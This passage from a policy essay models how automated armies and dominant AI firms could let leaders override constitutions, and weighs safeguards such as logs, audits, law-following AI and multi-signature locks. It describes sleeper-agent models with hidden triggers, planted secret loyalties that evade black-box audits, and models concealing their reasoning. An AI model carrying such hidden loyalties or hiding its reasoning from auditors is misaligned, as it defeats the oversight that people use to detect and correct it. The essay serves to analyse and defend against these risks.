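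This version of the argument does not need the motive premise. The usual remedies are also weaker in this case, because there is no unlawful order for officers to refuse and no missed election to signal when citizens should protest. A supermajority rule might even make matters worse. If taxing AI companies or giving citizens a share of them required a constitutional amendment, the companies could block it by influencing only 101 of the 300 legislators.

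Gradual disempowerment depends on AI continuing to improve until it can do nearly everything people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for explicitly or implicitly assuming uninterrupted progress. If progress stopped while employers still needed many human workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power. A slow process also gives legislatures time to act, but only if enough people notice it before companies can block reform.

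### A president with 40 per cent of the legislature and an automated army

Suppose a president's party holds 120 of the 300 seats in the legislature, and that amending the constitution or removing the president takes a two-thirds vote. The president needs 31 more votes to pass an ordinary law and 80 more to amend the constitution. The opposition's 180 members are 20 votes short of removing the president. Lawfully, then, the president can block removal but can't extend the term.

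Suppose the army consists of machines that obey only the president, and the president's party has a 0.4 chance of winning each later election. Obeying the constitution is worth 46 to the president, including the current term. Overriding it is worth 85 if the army gives the president a 0.9 chance of success and the attempt subtracts 5 from the payoff. A president who wants to stay in office would therefore override the constitution, even if every premise holds.

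The replacement premise is the most likely to fail in practice, because an automated army doesn't collect taxes or repair power stations. If officials, engineers and suppliers stopped cooperating, they might reduce the president's chance of success to 0.6 and raise the president's losses from the attempt to 30. Overriding would then be worth only 30, less than obeying, so the president would obey. But each of them would have to expect the others to join in, and a president who could replace them too would have little to fear from their refusal.

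If the machines instead refuse orders to arrest legislators or to disregard a vote, the replacement premise fails for a different reason. The machines do the soldiers' work but can still refuse orders, as soldiers could. If the machines accept orders only when a court also approves, the control premise fails unless the president controls the court.

The two-thirds rule does nothing to stop this president. If the opposition has reason to think the army would obey an unlawful order, the rule may even keep the opposition from removing the president in time. Requiring fewer votes to transfer command of automated weapons would help, but only if the vote changed who controlled the weapons.

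### A firm with the best model and no army

A firm with an unmatched AI model might want to stop the legislature from breaking it up. The replacement premise fails, because the firm has no soldiers and still depends on suppliers of electricity and chips, on customers, and on courts that protect its property. The control premise holds, since a few executives may control the model, but the model does not yet give them enough power to resist the state.

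Suppose a direct challenge to the state has a 0.1 chance of success and would cost the firm 40. The challenge is then worth −30 to the firm, so it would do better to accept a break-up, even one that left it with nothing. Its AI model might still help it win votes. If it persuaded 200 legislators to protect it, the supermajority rule would have been followed, however unfair the campaign. To protect itself, the public would then need lobbying rules and rival sources of advice rather than a higher threshold.

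The firm's position could change if it supplied an army with secretly loyal systems, allied itself with a president who already had an army, or grew until it owned most of the country's resources. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how likely the last route is, but they note that the firm might become the government in practice without breaking any law. The state would be strongest at the beginning, so it would have to act while the firm was still making money for many people and had done nothing illegal.

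### Two rivals with equal AI

Suppose two rival parties each hold 120 of the 300 seats and control equally powerful AI, while smaller parties hold the other 60. An amendment needs 200 votes, so neither rival can pass one without the other, even if all the smaller parties support it. The dependence premise fails here. Each rival may not need soldiers and taxpayers, but its opponent can still seriously harm it.

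Equal strength does not guarantee that both rivals will obey. Suppose each has an even chance of winning elections and an even chance of winning a fight. Obeying is worth 45 to the loser of an election. If a fight causes it losses of 30, fighting is worth 20, so it accepts the result. If machines do the fighting and the losses are only 5, fighting is also worth 45. The loser is then indifferent, and would fight if it slightly overestimated its own strength. The balance therefore depends on both similar AI and large losses from fighting.

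The rivals might also cooperate against everyone else. Suppose the constitution reserves 30 of the 100 for the rest of the population and leaves 35 for each rival. If the rivals overrode it together, with a 0.9 chance of success and a combined cost of 5, they would expect 85 between them, or 42.5 each, so both would gain. As with a single holder, no rule that left the rest of the population more than 15 could hold.

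In the junta model, members refuse to help remove a colleague when they fear being next. Two equal rivals have less reason for that fear, because neither would be strong enough to remove the other afterwards. This makes it safer for them to combine against the smaller parties and the public.

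## Safeguards tested by who would enforce them

Most proposals for keeping powerful AI under constitutional control add more written rules, and a president who can ignore a two-thirds vote may be able to ignore those too. It therefore helps to ask the same four questions about every proposal:

1. Who loses if somebody breaks the safeguard?
2. Can those people see the breach?
3. Can they do anything about it?
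4. Could they still do it once somebody has a decisive AI advantage?

A residents' association that requires two signatures on every cheque is well protected against its treasurer. The bank can see when a signature is missing and refuse the cheque, and it would have to repay the residents if it paid out on only one. It could still refuse if the treasurer became the richest person in the building, because his money would give him no power over the bank.

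The table gives short answers for the main proposals about AI. Law-following AI is designed to refuse illegal instructions, whoever gives them.

| Safeguard | Who loses from a breach | Can they see it? | Can they act? | Could they still act against a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and experts for legislatures and courts | Legislators, judges and the public | Yes, if their AI is independent of the executive | By votes and rulings that others must carry out | Only if soldiers or machines obey the vote |
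| Logs open to other branches | The same people | Yes, if they hold their own copy | They can investigate and publish | Hardly |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Users and the public | Only with deep access to the model | Buyers can reject the model | Not if it already runs the army |
| Several military suppliers | The armed forces and the public | Partly | The other systems can resist | Yes, if they have orders to |
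| Limits on the force one person commands | Other commanders and the public | Not easily, because software can change overnight | Other commanders can refuse to join | Yes, while they control separate forces |
| Law-following AI | The targets of an unlawful order | Partly, through tests | The AI itself refuses | Yes, until somebody rewrites it |
| Outside board that can delay a release | The public and competitors | Yes, if it has access | It can delay the release | Not if the company uses the model privately |
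| Voluntary pledges | The public | Sometimes | Mainly by criticising | No |

### Expertise and records for the other branches

A legislative committee can't supervise an agency if the agency's AI makes more decisions in an hour than the committee can read in a year. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* therefore recommends training legislators and judges to use AI, building tools for them and bringing in technical experts. It also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise the US Congress.

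These systems would need to be independent of the ones the executive uses. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, point out that congressional offices largely use the same commercial AI products as the public, and that every branch draws on the same few models. If one of those models were biased towards the president, it could mislead both an agency and the committee investigating it.

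Better advice could help the 101 members of a blocking minority notice that a dull-looking bill would change the amendment rule. But it would not give them anyone to enforce their vote if the president ignored it. Such advice is mainly useful early, while a legislature can still refuse to fund a dangerous system.

Forethought also wants governments to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use, with automatic alerts to a court or a legislative committee when a system behaves suspiciously. Suppliers would struggle to keep these logs, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Because an order typed to an AI system would leave a written record, logs could settle disputes that now depend on memory, such as whether President Yoon told General Kwak to drag people out of South Korea's Assembly.

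The text of an order is better evidence than the AI's account of its own reasoning. In 2024, researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Dillingham and colleagues write that simple attempts to remove the hidden trigger instead taught the models to conceal their reasoning.

An executive that holds the only copy of the logs can delete or classify them. If the legislature received a second copy as the logs were written, a president who wanted to hide an order would have to cut the connection, and everyone in the legislature would notice. A monthly delivery would be much less useful in a crisis that lasts only hours, as South Korea's did.

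### Audits for secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that escape black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question the model and study its answers. It also reports that one widely deployed model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

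Access makes a large difference to what auditors find. In an experiment that Dillingham and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to discover it. The teams that could examine the model's trained parameters and training data succeeded, but the team that could only query the model failed. Most outside auditors have no more access than that team had.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 language models for testing auditing methods. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and does not admit to it when asked. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check which methods find it. Methods that work on these models may not work on a company that is determined to hide something and has more money and computing power than its auditors.

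An imperfect audit can still deter. Suppose a company executive would gain 20 from planting a loyalty in a model undetected, and lose 30 through prosecution and lost sales if caught. Planting it is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 0.4. An audit limited to questions might detect it with a chance of 0.1, while one with full access might reach 0.6, which is enough to deter. But the loss of 30 depends on courts and customers who can still impose it. If the model already controls the army's weapons when the auditors find the loyalty, the executive may lose nothing. Auditors therefore have to examine each version before anyone deploys it.

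The choice of auditor matters as much as the method. In the United States, the bodies best placed to test models for the government are all in the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president. The executive also has a great deal of influence over AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, and the executive controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues think a company might bias its models without being asked, in the hope of better treatment.

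They propose a technical team under Congress, with legal authority to test the models that the government uses and to report publicly where possible. The team would work best when the president's opponents control Congress. If the president's party controls both houses, it can appoint a friendly director. Requiring two-thirds of each house to approve the director would usually give the other party a say, though the parties might then leave the post empty for years.

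### Several suppliers and the dispute over military use

Buying military AI from several companies limits what any one of them can do, but the benefit depends on how the systems respond to one another. If each supplier independently has a 0.1 chance of delivering systems with a hidden loyalty, using three suppliers cuts the chance that all the systems are compromised to 0.001, but raises the chance that some are to 0.27. This makes the army safer if the two sound suppliers' systems would stop the compromised ones. It may make the army less safe if they wouldn't, because, as Davidson argued, plotters who control a tenth of the systems might win if the rest do nothing. The army therefore needs standing orders for responding to compromised systems, and officers outside the president's immediate circle who can give those orders.

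Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to get around a company that objects to an order. If each of four suppliers has an independent 0.5 chance of refusing an abusive contract, the chance that at least one accepts is about 0.94.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Department of Defense) shows what one supplier's refusal can achieve. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic make its Claude models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which it did not believe its technology was ready to power. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never publicly given an American company. Anthropic sued in California and Washington, calling the action retaliatory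 and unlawful.

The department has a reasonable democratic case for its demand. Voters can remove the officials who set military policy but not a company's executives, so it seems odd for a company to forbid what the law allows. The case for Anthropic is that the law may lag behind the technology, and a company that understands a system's faults should be free not to sell it for work the system cannot do safely. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company, but argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should settle these questions and that no chief executive's resolve can replace them.

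The supplier's veto did poorly on the four questions. Anthropic could refuse the new terms, but the department could punish it for refusing. In March US forces reportedly still used Claude, through Palantir's software, to identify targets in Iran because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly. The government's dependence on Claude did not let Anthropic stop a use it disliked. Such limits would hold only if a legislature imposed them on every supplier and gave somebody outside the department a way to check that they were followed.

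### Limits on the force one person commands

Forethought suggests limiting how many autonomous weapons one person may command, which would restore some of the protection that came from needing many soldiers. It also suggests requiring several people to authorise some operations and using technical means to confine weapons to certain areas. In the United States only a departmental directive governs autonomous weapons, and a future administration could withdraw it at any time.

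Suppose clearing a legislature takes 1,000 machines and each officer may command at most 100, so the president needs ten officers. Each officer has a 0.3 chance of obeying. If the ten officers responsible for the capital are fixed in advance, the chance that all ten obey is about six in a million. But if the president can choose any ten of the army's 60 drone commanders, about 18 will be willing on average, so the president will almost certainly find enough. A limit on how many machines each officer commands is therefore much weaker if the president can reassign machines or replace officers at short notice.

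Software makes the rule easy to break in secret. An army can't hide a new division for long, but an engineer could raise a limit from 100 to 10,000 by changing one number. The commanders who would lose influence have a motive to object, so they should be able to inspect the limit on one another's systems. Each should also be able to disconnect the machines in his own area from a central command. Without that ability, the commanders' authority would be nominal and the central command would hold all the actual power.

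### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm the person they work for. A henchman might avoid minor offences so as not to draw attention to serious ones, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

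Human officials may refuse an unlawful order for fear of prison, but AI has no such fear by default. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of a warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine as punishment, damaging his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI system ran the prison, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person and the state may be immune. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), few of the scholars at a meeting in Cambridge disputed that legal liability will deter government AI less than it deters human officials.

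Under the proposal, developers would train an agent to find and apply the relevant law, as a conscientious official would, instead of translating statutes into computer code. Current systems can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. The agent need not obey every minor rule, but it should follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and it would have to pass a test of whether it follows them before the government could deploy it. Further measures could include treating the official acts of uncertified agents as void, or using chips that run only certified agents.

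A machine that does not carry out unlawful orders has an advantage over audits and logs, because nobody else needs to discover the order in time. The weakness of this safeguard is that somebody has to determine what the law is.

An AI could predict how a court would rule, ignoring the possibility of bribing the judges or getting a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require AI that sometimes rejects them. A larger problem is that the court itself may be captured. An AI that followed El Salvador's replacement judges would have accepted President Bukele's bid for a second consecutive term and helped to run the election.

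The AI could rely on its own reading of the constitution instead, but a faulty reading might stop an entire government at once, so a narrower rule seems safer. Forethought suggests that, at a minimum, government AI should not help undermine the constitutional order, though it admits this would be hard to assess. Developers could make it easier by listing acts that anyone can recognise, such as preventing legislators from meeting, cancelling an election that is due, or taking orders from a president whose term has ended. Such a list would have covered the orders to clear South Korea's Assembly, but not El Salvador's amendments, which passed with the required votes.

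Existing law is also an incomplete guide to what AI should do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that actions harmless when people take them could do damage when billions of AI agents take them quickly, and that legal ideas such as intent are hard to apply to machines. An AI that reliably obeys the law would also help an autocrat whose laws require citizens to report dissidents. Law-following AI therefore helps most in countries that already have tolerable laws and independent courts, and it can do little to create them.

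### Who can rewrite the instructions

Somebody could retrain an AI that refuses an unlawful order, or replace it with one that obeys. The problem of who guards the guards then becomes one of who controls the next version. AI companies write documents, called constitutions or model specifications, to guide their models' behavior. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic wrote that document for its general-access models, and the company told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it.

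Letting the government write AI constitutions does not solve the problem. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warn that a government able to rewrite one model's constitution could rewrite its successor's in the opposite direction. They expect the First Amendment to prevent the US government from dictating much of the content of these documents. The government has more freedom as a buyer, since it can refuse to buy models that do not meet its specifications. But the executive does most of the buying, so Congress would have to write the essential requirements into law to keep one president from changing them alone.

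A technical lock could require several bodies to consent to a rewrite. Suppose government data centres and weapons run a model only if enough of five bodies have digitally signed it. The five could be the army, the highest court, the two largest parties in the legislature and an independent auditor. The figures below assume that each body has a 0.2 chance of yielding to pressure to sign an abusive change and a 0.9 chance of approving an urgent repair in time, independently of the others.

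| Signatures required | Chance an abusive change passes | Chance an urgent repair passes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.007 | 0.92 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0003 | 0.59 |

A four-of-five supermajority, which any two bodies can block, looks like a sensible compromise. The hardware does the counting, whereas in a legislature people must decide whether to respect the count. These figures depend on the bodies being independent and would mean little if one agency managed all five signing keys.

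The bodies could also sign certificates that expire after, say, 60 days. A president who seized power would need fresh signatures to keep the machines running, so opponents could shut the machines down by refusing to sign. Parliaments have used a similar device by voting money for an army one year at a time. But a party could also threaten to let the army's systems shut down unless it got its way on taxes.

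Even this lock needs people to enforce it, because whoever has the machines could try to remove it, build new machines without it or force the key-holders to sign. But replacing thousands of chips takes technicians, parts and time, whereas changing an instruction may take one person a few minutes. That delay gives the legislature, rival commanders and the public a chance to respond while they still have some power. The lock has to be in place before anyone has a decisive advantage, because afterwards nobody may be able to insist on it.

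### Pledges, accords and statutes

Several companies have promised to restrain themselves, and these promises vary in how easily their makers can withdraw them.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective from 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The reasoning is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. But although the change was public, nobody outside the company could stop it.

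In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and examine its systems. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators should see far more than auditors who can only query a finished model, including systems the public never uses. Whether they can act on what they see depends on their contracts. They would not be independent of a company that paid them, could dismiss them and decided what they could publish.

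On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Supporters can say that six competitors accepted common terms without waiting years for legislation. But the president chooses the official who will oversee it, so it is better suited to catching a careless company than to detecting cooperation between a company and the president.

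Illinois has gone further with a law that requires independent audits from 2028. Companies can't withdraw from a law as they can from a pledge, and the people of Illinois can hold their legislators responsible for enforcing it. The legislature could still repeal or weaken the law, and the audits would come too late if somebody gained a decisive advantage before 2028. A single state would also struggle to inspect classified federal systems.

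Andrew Hall has proposed an outside board with the power to delay a model's release. Such a board could act, which evaluators may be unable to do. But if it controlled only public release, it could increase the danger from a company's exclusive access to a new model. Suppose a company's staff normally have a new model to themselves for six weeks, and the board delays release by three months. The public is safer from misuse during the delay, but the company has exclusive access for more than four months. The board would therefore also need power over internal use, at least for tasks such as training the next model or finding flaws in other people's software.

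The board's members would also need secure terms and a budget that neither the company nor the president could cut. Otherwise the company could replace them the first time they delayed something valuable. Writing the board's powers into the company's charter would help only if changing the charter required the consent of the board or a court.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Companies and parties are more likely to accept such limits while each might end up on the losing side. Suppose two rivals expect one of them to gain a large lead in AI. Without limits, the leader gets 90 and the other gets 5. With enforceable limits, the leader gets 60 and the other gets 40. A rival that thinks it has an even chance of leading expects 47.5 without limits and 50 with them, so it prefers the limits. If it puts its chance of leading above about 54%, it does better by refusing them.

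In late 2026 the developers were so close, and had overtaken one another so often, that few could be confident of staying ahead. Political parties are in a similar position before an election whose winner will control an automated army. Overconfidence can still prevent an agreement. If both rivals put their chances of leading at 0.6, both will refuse limits, even though they can't both be right. But fear of being left with 5 may persuade even a moderate favourite to accept them.

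An early promise is not enough, because the leader will later prefer 90 to 60, which is Powell's commitment problem again. The agreement has to change what the leader can do by the time the leader pulls ahead. Setting up shared signing keys, separate military suppliers and a funded team of auditors under the legislature early is worth more than promising to create them once the technology becomes dangerous.

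### What dividing control costs

Getting consent from several bodies takes longer than getting it from one. An extra two days may not matter when a tax office updates its software, but it could matter a great deal when a hospital network or air-defence system has a newly discovered flaw. Governments can shorten the delay by letting one body approve urgent repairs that lapse after a few days unless the others agree. They would have to define an urgent repair narrowly, because a leader who wanted to remove the law-following rules would probably call that a repair too.

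Giving more people access also raises the chance of a leak. If each organisation that holds a copy of a model has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing it to thieves each year, the chance that at least one of ten does is about 18 per cent. But a body doesn't need a copy to withhold its consent. A court can hold a signing key without holding the model, and auditors can work inside the developer's secure building. Some risk to secrecy is unavoidable, because evaluators who find a serious problem still need a lawful way to tell the legislature, even when the system is classified.

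Foreign competition is the hardest objection to dismiss. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that a testing requirement might slow the government's use of AI, and that foreign rivals might not slow down. Forethought shares this concern and argues that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives. For example, a country could lose a war if it needed four signatures to return fire and its enemy needed none.

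Much of the danger to a constitution comes from the use of force at home. A government could therefore let commanders use automated weapons quickly against an attack from abroad, but require signatures from the court and the opposition before anyone could use them in the capital. Technical limits on where the weapons operate would make this rule harder to evade. These restrictions would do little to hinder the military in a foreign war, though a president could still claim that protesters were foreign agents.
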